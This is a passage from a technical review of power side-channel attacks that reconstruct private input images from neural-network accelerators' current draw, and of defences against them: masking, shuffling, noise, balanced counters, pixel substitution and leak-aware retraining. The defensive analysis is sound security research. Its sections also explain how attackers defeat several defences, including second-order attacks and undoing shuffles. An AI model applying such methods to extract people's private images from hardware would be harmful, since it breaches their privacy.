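where j runs from 0 to 7. For example, suppose three of the nine pixels have a grey level of 200, which is 11001000 in binary, and the rest are black. Ideally, a is ⅓ for bits 3, 6 and 7 and 0 for the others, so b = (8 + 64 + 128)/3 ≈ 67. This is the average of the nine pixels.

Even a perfect measurement would therefore give a slightly blurred picture. But because each bit has its own cycle, the attacker can weight it correctly. This avoids a problem with Hamming weight, which makes grey levels 127 and 128 look very different.

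Images recovered from the chip's two supply lines had structural similarities of 0.68 and 0.71 to the original. The same calculation with the true input bits scored 0.92, so most of the loss came from estimating those bits from the current. The attack needed no training images or knowledge of the weights, but it required access to the chip's supply pins and knowledge of the array's size and the order in which it processes bits. The scores come from a single scan.

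The chip computes 40,960 one-bit products in every cycle, but they do not hide the pixels because they all belong to the same window. A 1 in the input activates an entire row, so adding columns should strengthen the signal. Adding kernels should have the same effect in a digital design that applies them all to one window.

This leak does not depend on the reuse of equal pixels. The chip reuses data by keeping the weights in place from cycle to cycle, but it receives each pixel again for every window that contains it. It also resets its summing circuits to a middle voltage between cycles, so repeating a pixel does not save their switching energy. The current tracks the number of 1s in the present input, regardless of earlier inputs. A large white area would appear bright in the recovered image, whereas a passive attack on a line buffer would show it as hollow.

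## Masking the pixels with random numbers

Wei and colleagues proposed a defence against their attack but did not test it. Before the convolution, the accelerator adds a random number to each pixel, so the convolution unit never handles a true pixel value. Afterwards, the accelerator subtracts the kernel-weighted sum of those random numbers from the result. Cryptographers call this masking, and they call the random number and the masked pixel the two shares of the secret pixel value.

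The output stays the same because convolution is linear. For pixels p, random numbers r and weights w,

Σ w(p + r) − Σ w r = Σ w p

The example below uses the earlier kernel, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, and a window that contains one bright column.

```
Pixels            Random numbers     Masked pixels
0   0   200        17  203   58       17  203  258
0   0   200       140    9   91      140    9  291
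0   0   200        66  120  231       66  120  431

Total: 600        Total: 157         Total: 757
```

Subtracting 157 from 757 gives 600, the result of convolving the true pixels.

### One random number for the whole image

Adding the same random number to every pixel would save work but leave equal pixels equal. The random part of the output would be that number times the sum of the weights, which is 0 for this kernel, so there would be nothing to subtract. But if the number were 100, a black background would become a uniform grey, and the window registers would switch as little as before.

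The table applies the bit-change model to nine 8-bit window registers. Masked values wrap around from 255 to 0. Each edge lies between the last two columns of the strip.

| Random numbers | Plain black area | Edge from 0 to 200 | Edge from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| 100 added to every pixel | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| A new number for each pixel (average) | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Masking the pixels with a shared random number changes how many bits flip at an edge, but two different pixels still have different masked values, so at least one bit flips and the outline remains visible.

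A new number for each row would fail for the same reason, because each register takes over the pixel of its horizontal neighbour. Reusing one pattern of different numbers for every picture would stop the simple outline attack, but a profiling attacker could record the power trace of a blank image and look for cycles in the victim's trace that drew the same power. The random numbers therefore have to differ from pixel to pixel and from run to run.

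### The energy cost of fresh random numbers

With a fresh random number for each pixel, two neighbouring masked pixels are independent even if the true pixels are equal. Each register bit then changes with probability ½, so the expected number of changes per cycle is

9 × 8 × ½ = 36

The count varies by about four from cycle to cycle, whatever the picture shows. This result is derived from the switching model rather than measured, and it leaves out the adders behind the registers.

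With masking, a blank background causes 1.5 times as much register switching as the sharpest black-and-white edge did without it. The chip also has to convolve the random numbers, which adds another 36 expected changes. Outside the window, all 84 registers of the line buffer receive random values too. They flip 336 bits per cycle on average, whereas an unmasked buffer full of black pixels flips none. A second buffer for the random numbers would flip another 336.

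Masking therefore loses the energy savings from equal neighbouring pixels. The line buffer still saves memory fetches. Hardware that skips zeros would lose nearly all its benefit on the masked values, since an 8-bit zero stays zero after masking only once in 256 times.

### Arithmetic that wraps round

Adding a random number to a pixel by ordinary addition does not hide the pixel completely. The sum of two 8-bit numbers needs nine bits, and the ninth bit is always 0 for a black pixel but equals 1 for a white pixel with 255 of the 256 possible random numbers. By the same switching model, a black-and-white edge would add about three flips to the average of 36, which an attacker could detect by averaging many recordings of one picture.

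Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *MaskedNet*, describe the equivalent problem for subtraction. When their circuit subtracts a random 8-bit number from a pixel, the result is positive about 75% of the time for pixels in the brighter half of the range and 25% of the time for those in the darker half, so the sign bit leaks information about the pixel's brightness.

Modular arithmetic removes this bias. If r is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K − 1, then so is the remainder of p + r after division by K, whatever p is. But K has to be large enough to give every possible final output a distinct value. The example kernel can produce totals from −765 to 765, so the smallest suitable power of two is 2,048. The registers then need 11 bits instead of eight, and the expected number of changes in the window rises from 36 to about 50.

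In *ModuloNET*, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) designed a whole network around arithmetic modulo K. With K = 8,192, the error rate on MNIST was 35.9% because too many sums wrapped round. They chose K = 32,768, which requires 15-bit numbers and gave an error rate of 1.23%, compared with 0.96% for an ordinary binarised network.

### Keeping the shares apart

Each share looks random by itself, but the two together reveal the pixel. Suppose the chip used one register for both, first for r and then for p + r. A black background pixel has p = 0, so the register would receive the value it already held, and again no bits would flip, despite the fresh random numbers.

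Logic gates can also mix the shares briefly. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, and until they settle, the gate may produce short false outputs called glitches. If both shares feed the same logic, a glitch can depend on the true value. A threshold implementation prevents this by dividing the calculation so that no part of the logic receives every share of a secret. To protect against attacks on single measurements, the usual method needs two shares for a linear step and three for a product of two secret values. Dubey and colleagues instead used domain-oriented masking, which needs only two shares because it adds a fresh random bit and places a register before the point where the parts combine.

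Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting the random part straight after the convolution, but this would put the true output in a register. In a plain area of the image, that output stays constant, so the register's bits would rarely switch and a weaker version of the leak would remain. To avoid this, the chip has to carry both shares through the following layers, including the nonlinear steps.

ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, is hard to compute on masked values. If the masked total is 70 and the random part is 120, the true total is −50 and ReLU should give 0. Applying ReLU to the two numbers separately leaves both unchanged, so their difference is still −50. The circuit has to find the sign of the true total without ever calculating that total in unmasked form.

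MaskedNet solves this for a binarised network, which keeps only the sign of each total. A chain of 19 lookup tables works through the two shares bit by bit, starting with the lowest, and hides each carry with a new random bit. At the output, the hardware finds the class with the highest score. If one score has shares a₁ and a₂ and another has shares b₁ and b₂, the circuit calculates a₁ − b₂ and a₂ − b₁, then uses the same chain to find the sign of their sum, without ever adding the two shares of one score together.

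### Masked accelerators

Most masked accelerators protect the network's weights from an attacker who knows the inputs. But they split the pixels much as Wei and colleagues suggest, because an attacker who does not know the random numbers cannot predict the sums inside the adders.

| Design | Secret it was built to protect | Area | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Weights | 2.7 times the lookup tables | 2.3 times the cycles |
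| BoMaNet | Weights | 5.9 times | 3.5% more |
| ModuloNET, fully connected network | Weights | 3.1 times the lookup tables | 0.03% more |
| ModuloNET, convolutional network | Weights | 1.9 times the lookup tables | 0.5% more |
| Threshold-implementation chip | Weights and inputs | 1.64 times | Apparently 1.4 times |

The MaskedNet figures come from the counts of cycles and lookup tables. The paper's abstract gives 2.8 times for delay and 2.3 times for area, which seems to swap the two. An attack on the weights succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but still failed with 100,000 traces when they were on. MaskedNet still uses ordinary subtraction and hides the sign bit with specially balanced gates, but this bit began to leak after about 40,000 traces.

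*BoMaNet* (2020) describes the first accelerator with every step masked. It splits values bit by bit, which removes the sign problem but makes addition inefficient. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues later used a faster adder in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) and reduced the area-delay product from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unmasked design. They state that input privacy is out of scope.

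ModuloNET is cheaper because it adds numbers in the ordinary way and needs bit-by-bit masking only for steps such as comparisons. It takes almost no extra time because a second adder handles the second share. Its test is also informative about pictures, although its purpose was to protect weights. The researchers compared a million traces of one fixed input with a million traces of random inputs, using the statistic

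t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where μ is the mean power at one moment, s² its variance and n the number of traces. A value beyond ±4.5 would show that average power depends on the input. The masked hidden and output layers stayed within this limit, as did the convolution and pooling steps of the convolutional version. To keep the recordings short, the fully connected test network had 64 nodes per hidden layer instead of 1,024.

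The input layer needed a different circuit for this test. ModuloNET normally loads unmasked pixels and masks them while it processes that layer, so the unmasked pixels would have affected the result. The test version masked all the pixels first and stored both shares. Loading unmasked pixels does not help an attacker who already knows the picture, but one who wants the picture could target the moment of loading. To prevent this, the camera or the decryption circuit would have to deliver each pixel already split into two shares.

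In *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs*, Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) aimed to protect inputs as well as model parameters, and they included health monitors among their examples. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* reports overheads of 64% more area and 5.5 times the energy for the chip. The chip gets its random numbers from a cipher called Trivium, according to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023).

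*BlackJack* (2023) describes a masked accelerator that takes 1.4 times as long and covers only fully connected layers. It is apparently this one, since the area overhead is the same. If so, the result does not show how much overhead masking would add to a convolution engine with a line buffer. The 5.5-fold energy use is still a concern, since saving energy is a main reason to build an accelerator.

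Masking is also possible in software. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) presents masked operations for small embedded devices and proves them secure, including when combined. The measured slowdown was about two to five times.

Recent work continues to focus on protecting weights. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) still lists masking among the main defences for them. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) points out that masking requires extensive hardware changes, so nobody can add it to an Edge TPU already on the market. The alternative it proposes protects only the weights. No masked accelerator from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been built to protect private inputs.

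*Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* (Morshedzadeh, Hajimohammadali and Jahanian, 2025) describes a design that resembles ModuloNET but would not hide an outline. It replaces each number with its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. With divisors of 7, 15 and 16, for example, a pixel of 200 becomes 4, 5 and 8. This made an attack on the weights up to three times harder. But the remainders involve no random numbers, so equal pixels always have equal remainders, and a line buffer holding them would show just as little activity in a plain background.

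### Combining measurements of both shares

Masking with two shares removes the link between a pixel and the average power, but the way the two shares vary together still depends on the pixel. Suppose the chip masks a single secret bit by storing a random bit and a masked bit, which equals the random bit if the secret is 0 and its opposite if the secret is 1. The two stored bits then contain either no 1s or two if the secret is 0, and always exactly one if the secret is 1. The average number of 1s is one in both cases, but the number varies only when the secret is 0.

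An attack that uses this variation is called second-order. If the chip handles both shares at once, the attacker subtracts the average power from each reading, squares the result and averages the squares over many traces. If the chip handles them at different times, the attacker subtracts the average power at each time and multiplies the two results instead of squaring one. With more shares, the attacker has to combine more measurements, but each additional share needs its own convolution and more random numbers.

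On MaskedNet, a second-order attack succeeded after about 3,700 traces, roughly 18 times the 200 needed without masking. Dubey and colleagues used a board with little noise and expect all such attacks to need more traces on an ordinary device. Noise hinders a second-order attack more than an ordinary one because squaring or multiplying the readings amplifies the noise. When noise dominates, doubling it raises the number of traces needed by a factor of about four for an ordinary attack and 16 for a second-order one. Dubey and colleagues' later design also computes the neurons in a random order, and a second-order attack on it still failed with three million traces.

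The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for pictures. Suppose two convolution units process the masked pixels and the random numbers side by side, in 8-bit registers that wrap around. On a black background, the masked pixels equal the random numbers, so both units flip the same bits. Together they average 72 flips, with a variance of 72. When a white column enters, the units no longer flip all the same bits, so the variance falls to about 66, while the average stays at 72.

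Even without measurement noise, an attacker would need around 2,600 recordings of the same picture to separate these two variances reliably (by three standard errors). Without masking, one recording is enough to distinguish 0 flips from 24. If the victim processes the picture only once, its 64 kernel passes provide at most 64 recordings. The uncertainty in the variance is then about 13, twice the difference the attacker is looking for. This estimate also comes from the switching model and ignores the adders.

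A profiling attacker might need fewer recordings, because a trained network could learn to combine the shares across many cycles at once. Dubey and colleagues exclude profiling attacks from their threat model, and MaskedNet did not test them either. The attacks in earlier sections that recovered digits and speech from single traces were profiling attacks, but none targeted a masked accelerator.

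## Shuffling, balancing, noise and retraining

Masking hides the pixel values, but it needs a second convolution and loses the energy savings from equal pixels. Other defences change the order of operations, the amount of switching, the picture or the network's weights. Most published tests measured how well these defences protect weights, so a designer who wants to protect pictures often has to judge from how a defence works whether it will protect them.

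### Running the kernels in random order

Wei and colleagues suggest running the accelerator's kernels in a new random order for each picture. The template attack relies on knowing which power value came from which kernel, so a random order would make its search return the wrong patches. They expect this to prevent a recognisable reconstruction but did not test it.

A profiling attacker could probably adapt by sorting the values in each template. The accelerator runs all 64 kernels on every picture, so each patch produces the same 64 values whatever order the kernels run in, and the attacker would not need to match values to kernels. Sorting would still distinguish the two patches compared earlier, because one flipped four output bits under both kernels, while the other flipped six under one and four under the other. Sorting would lose some information in other cases, and nobody appears to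 have tried it.

Shuffling the kernels does not affect background detection, which needs only one trace from any kernel. It also does not stop an attacker from summing all 64 passes to reduce noise, because the total is the same in any order.

### Processing the pixels in random order

To hide the outline, the accelerator would have to process the windows in random order, so the attacker could not tell where a quiet cycle belongs in the picture. This would undo the line buffer's data reuse, because the accelerator would have to fetch all nine pixels for every window. For a 28 × 28 image, that is 6,084 fetches per pass instead of 784, or 7.8 times as many. Successive windows would also come from unrelated parts of the picture, so the registers would less often already hold the right values.

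Shuffling whole rows would add less overhead. Each of the 26 output rows needs three image rows, which takes 2,184 fetches in total, 2.8 times the usual number. But the attacker would recover every row of the silhouette intact, and could probably put the rows back in order because neighbouring rows of a picture look alike. Starting at a random row and wrapping round would add almost no overhead, but it would only shift the picture up or down.

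### Measured shuffling designs

Published shuffling designs are meant to stop an attacker from stealing weights by recording many traces with known inputs and looking for the same multiplication at the same moment in each. Dubey and colleagues cite a rule that if shuffling leaves the multiplication at that moment in only one of every p traces, the attacker needs p² times as many traces.

One masked accelerator starts each layer at a randomly chosen neuron and processes the rest in order, wrapping around at the end. With 1,024 neurons, the rule gives a factor of about a million. Only the starting address in memory changes, so the shuffling added 16 lookup tables and 10 flip-flops to a design with thousands of each.

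This accelerator still reads the pixels in their usual order. Dubey and colleagues decided against shuffling them too because an image has 784 pixels, which is not a power of two, so an unbiased random choice among them would take a varying amount of time. The random starting neuron reduced the leakage that a statistical test had detected while the first layer loaded unmasked pixels.

*BlackJack* adds a shuffling unit to a small ARM processor, which increases area by 2.46%, power by 3.28% and time by 0.56%. *BlackJack* estimates that stealing the 64 weights of one shuffled neuron would take 64! traces, or 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces per second. This assumes that the attacker has to cover every possible order. Under the p² rule, the attacker needs only 64² = 4,096 times as many traces as without shuffling. The same researchers recovered unprotected weights from 100 traces, so about 410,000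 would be enough, which would take less than seven minutes at the same rate. *BlackJack* also shuffles the neurons, which raises this number considerably but still leaves it far below 64!.

The random order must also stay secret. Programs usually generate it with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To choose the item, the program divides a random number by the number of items left and keeps the remainder. *BlackJack* showed that the power drawn by this division reveals the remainder, so an attacker can undo the shuffle.

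Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, disguise the division. Suppose the random number is 47 and ten items are left, so the program should choose item 7, the remainder when 47 is divided by 10. The program multiplies 47 by a secret number, here 3, and adds a random multiple of 10. Dividing the result by 10 leaves a remainder of 1. The program then multiplies this remainder by 7, which reverses the multiplication by 3 in arithmetic modulo 10, using a method that needs no division. The result is 7, but the attacker has seen only the 1. This added 4% to the running time for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% for one of 1,000.

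Brosch and colleagues consider shuffling best suited to small accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once, because a layer that runs entirely in parallel has no order to change. A line buffer multiplies all nine pixels of a window in the same cycle, so it can only shuffle kernels or windows.

When an attacker wants to recover the input image, shuffling has a different effect from the one the p² rule describes. If the accelerator shuffles the pixels, a single trace still shows roughly how many are black, but not where they are. Shuffling only the neurons or kernels leaves the pixels in their original order.

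### Noise

Added noise is the simplest defence, but Wei and colleagues warn that it gives no strong guarantee, because an attacker who knows how the noise is distributed can partly cancel it. The easiest way to do so is to average repeated traces of the same picture. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of traces, so noise that is ten times as strong forces the attacker to record 100 times as many. Averaging would not work on a hospital scan that passes through the accelerator once, because the attacker would have only one trace.

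Even one run of the 2018 accelerator contains 64 passes over the picture, and averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of eight. A sharp black-and-white edge causes 24 register flips, so the noise needs a cycle-to-cycle standard deviation of about 192 flips to match it after averaging.

Registers that flip independently at random are an inefficient source of noise because their flips largely average out. It would take about 147,000 of them, with some 74,000 flips per cycle, to produce as much variation as a block of 384 registers that either all flip or all stay still. The block would average only 192 flips per cycle, but the attacker would see two separate groups of readings and could remove the noise by subtracting 384 flips from the higher group.

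Blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 registers, each controlled by its own random bit, would avoid this. They would add 0 to 1,023 flips per cycle, with an average of about 512 and a standard deviation of about 295. That average is not far below the 672 flips per cycle in the two line buffers of a masked design. Noise strong enough to hide an outline in a single run could therefore use nearly as much energy as masking, while giving a weaker guarantee.

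An attacker with a trained network can succeed with only one trace, as the single-trace attacks on digits and speech showed, but a weak signal makes the attack harder.

### Circuits that always switch

A balanced circuit switches the same amount whatever the data. In dual-rail precharge logic, one wire carries each bit and a second carries its opposite. Both wires return to the same level between calculations, and then exactly one of them changes. The 72 bits of a 3 × 3 window would therefore cause 144 wire changes in every cycle, 72 as wires switch and 72 as they return, so a blank background would use as much power as a detailed picture.

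If the wires matched perfectly, neither a passive nor a profiling attacker would learn anything from this part of the circuit, even with unlimited traces. Real wires differ slightly, and the balanced gates in MaskedNet eventually leaked. Small imbalances may matter less for private pictures than for weights, because an attacker rarely gets thousands of traces of one picture.

In *Make it Darker*, Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues (2026) balanced only the part of a circuit that leaked most. Their binarised network runs inside a memory array, which compares each one-bit input with a one-bit weight. A counter then adds up the matches. An ordinary counter changes only when it receives a match, and the number of bits it flips varies. Going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), for example, flips four bits.

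The new counter uses Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit, and it changes by 1 in every cycle, so exactly one bit flips each time. A match always adds 1, while mismatches alternately add and subtract 1. For the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, where 1 is a match, the counter goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The number of mismatches is odd, so the circuit subtracts 1 at the end to get the correct total of 3. The circuit also takes the results from eight memory banks in random order.

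On an FPGA, an attack recovered weights from the unprotected version after 4,500 traces but failed on the protected version with a million. Mir and colleagues conclude that an attack would need an impractical number of traces, based on the tiny chance that a sequence of 16 random choices repeats. But a single result has a one-in-eight chance of arriving at a given moment, so under the p² rule shuffling alone multiplies the number of traces needed by 64, to 288,000. The balanced counter also lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 8.4 decibels, which by the paper's formula multiplies the number by another 48, to about 14 million. That is still a strong defence, but the test used too few traces to confirm this estimate.

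One of the tests is also relevant to private inputs. With the weights held constant, average power did not differ significantly between nearly fixed inputs and random ones. However, the test covered only the counting circuit, not the memory array or the wires that deliver the inputs.

In a 40-nanometre chip design, balancing the counting circuit added 37% to its area and 51.2% to its power, while masking it added 470% and 683%. The balanced circuit took no extra time, and the network's accuracy on MNIST fell by 0.48%.

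*Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) also compares counter designs for in-memory binarised networks. Equalising Hamming weight and Hamming distance, and duplicating circuitry to even out the power, worked better than traditional dual-rail logic. Both papers aim to protect the network's weights, and neither tests whether an attacker could recover a picture.

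### Substituting pixel values

Etim and colleagues tried changing the image before it reaches the accelerator. A fixed table replaces each of the 256 grey levels with another that has a different Hamming weight and is at most 30, 60 or 90 levels away. The replacement is the permitted value with the largest ratio of grey-level change to Hamming-weight change.

In practice, the rule changes every pixel's Hamming weight by only one but moves its grey level by most of the budget. With a budget of 90, for example, black (0) becomes 64 and white (255) becomes 191. This is the reverse of what the victim needs, because the attacker observes Hamming weights while the victim's network uses grey levels. A rule that favoured steps such as 127 to 128, which changes the Hamming weight by six, would disturb the attacker more and the victim less.

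Etim and colleagues measured the effect in software on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the accuracy of two of the five classifier types, first as the victim's network and then as the attacker's.

| Classifier | No defence | Budget 30 | Budget 60 | Budget 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, victim | 72.4% | 28.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| VGG-19, attacker | 63.6% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 52.9% |
| VGG-19, attacker after retraining | – | 57.4% | 57.2% | 54.7% |
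| ConvNeXt, victim | 84.1% | 73.2% | 45.7% | 49.8% |
| ConvNeXt, attacker | 74.2% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt, attacker after retraining | – | 73.4% | 73.4% | 71.5% |

The defence reduced the victim's accuracy far more than the attacker's. Retraining on substituted pictures helped all five of the attacker's classifiers at the largest budget, and the best of them, ConvNeXt, came within three points of its accuracy without the defence. At smaller budgets, the short retraining made two of the classifiers slightly worse, but an attacker could keep the original versions. Etim and colleagues apparently retrained only the attacker's classifiers. A victim could also retrain on substituted pictures, which would probably recover some of its lost accuracy.

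The defence looked better in the small hardware test, where the number of high-contrast photographs recognised by at least one classifier fell from six to three at a budget of 30.

Substitution would not protect a line buffer from background detection, because a fixed table maps equal pixels to equal values, so a uniform background stays uniform. Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust defence needs random or input-dependent changes. They point to AIAShield, which crafts noise to mislead the attacker's classifier, but they did not test it.

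Random changes to pixels would have to be large to hide an outline. Suppose the accelerator randomised the lowest four bits of every pixel, which can change its grey level by up to 15. In the bit-count model, processing a black background would then flip 18 register bits per cycle on average, with a standard deviation of 3, while processing a black-and-white edge would flip about 30. An attacker could still find most of the edges from a single pass.

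### Training the network to leak less

Meyers's thesis describes a defence that changes only the victim network's weights. Training normally adjusts weights by calculating how each one affects the error, but nobody can make that calculation through a physical chip. The method therefore uses a second neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the chip:

1. Run many combinations of images and weights on the accelerator and record the power traces.
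2. Train the surrogate to predict the trace from the image and the weights.
3. Keep the surrogate fixed and train the victim network to do two things at once: classify images correctly and make the predicted trace the same for every image.

The accelerator must accept new weights without a rebuild, so it streams them from memory instead of fixing them in the circuit. The table shows how this change and the retraining affected a *Power2Picture* attack that used MNIST digits and a ZCU104 board.

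| Victim | Recognition accuracy | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed in the circuit | 65.75% | 0.56 |
| Weights streamed from memory | 38.70% | 0.34 |
| Weights streamed, network retrained to leak less | 22.07% | 0.25 |

In a conference poster, Meyers reports that the training reduces the attack's success rate by about 66%, from 65.75% to 22.07%. More than half of that fall came from streaming the weights, which adds switching that hides some of the leak. Retraining alone reduced the success rate by 43%, from 38.70% to 22.07%, which is still about twice the rate of guessing.

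The protected network lost less than 1% of its accuracy and needs no extra hardware or running time. Meyers presents the method as an addition to other defences, not a complete solution. He does not say whether the attacker trained a new generator on traces from the protected network. If not, an attacker who did so might do better than 22.07%.

Retraining cannot stop background detection on a line buffer, which works whatever the weights are.

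### The defences compared

*MACPruning* (2025) tries to protect weights by randomly skipping multiplications for less important pixels. Casalino and colleagues broke this defense in January 2026, recovering 96% of the important weights they targeted.

The table below also includes masking. "Passive" and "profiling" refer to attackers who want the picture.

| Defence | Attacker it stops or hinders | Evidence | Cost |
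|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Passive and profiling, in principle | Mostly tests of weight protection | 1.6 to 5.9 times the area in the designs above; no savings from equal pixels |
| Random kernel order | Profiling with a template | Argument by Wei and colleagues, no test | Probably small |
| Random window order | Passive and profiling, probably | No test | 7.8 times the pixel fetches |
| Random neuron order | Weight thief | Tests on masked accelerators and small processors | 16 lookup tables and 10 flip-flops, or 2.46% more area |
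| Noise | Passive with one trace, if the noise is strong | Estimate from the switching model | Possibly close to masking in energy |
| Balanced counter with shuffling | Weight thief | No weights recovered with a million traces | 37% more area and 51.2% more power in the counting circuit |
| Pixel substitution | Profiling, slightly | 50,000 photographs in software, six on hardware | VGG-19 accuracy falls from 72.4% to 28.5% at the smallest budget |
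| Training to leak less | Profiling with a trained network, partly | Recognition falls from 38.70% to 22.07% on one board | Less than 1% of accuracy |
| Random skipping of multiplications | Weight thief, until January 2026 | Broken by Casalino and colleagues | Little accuracy or running time |
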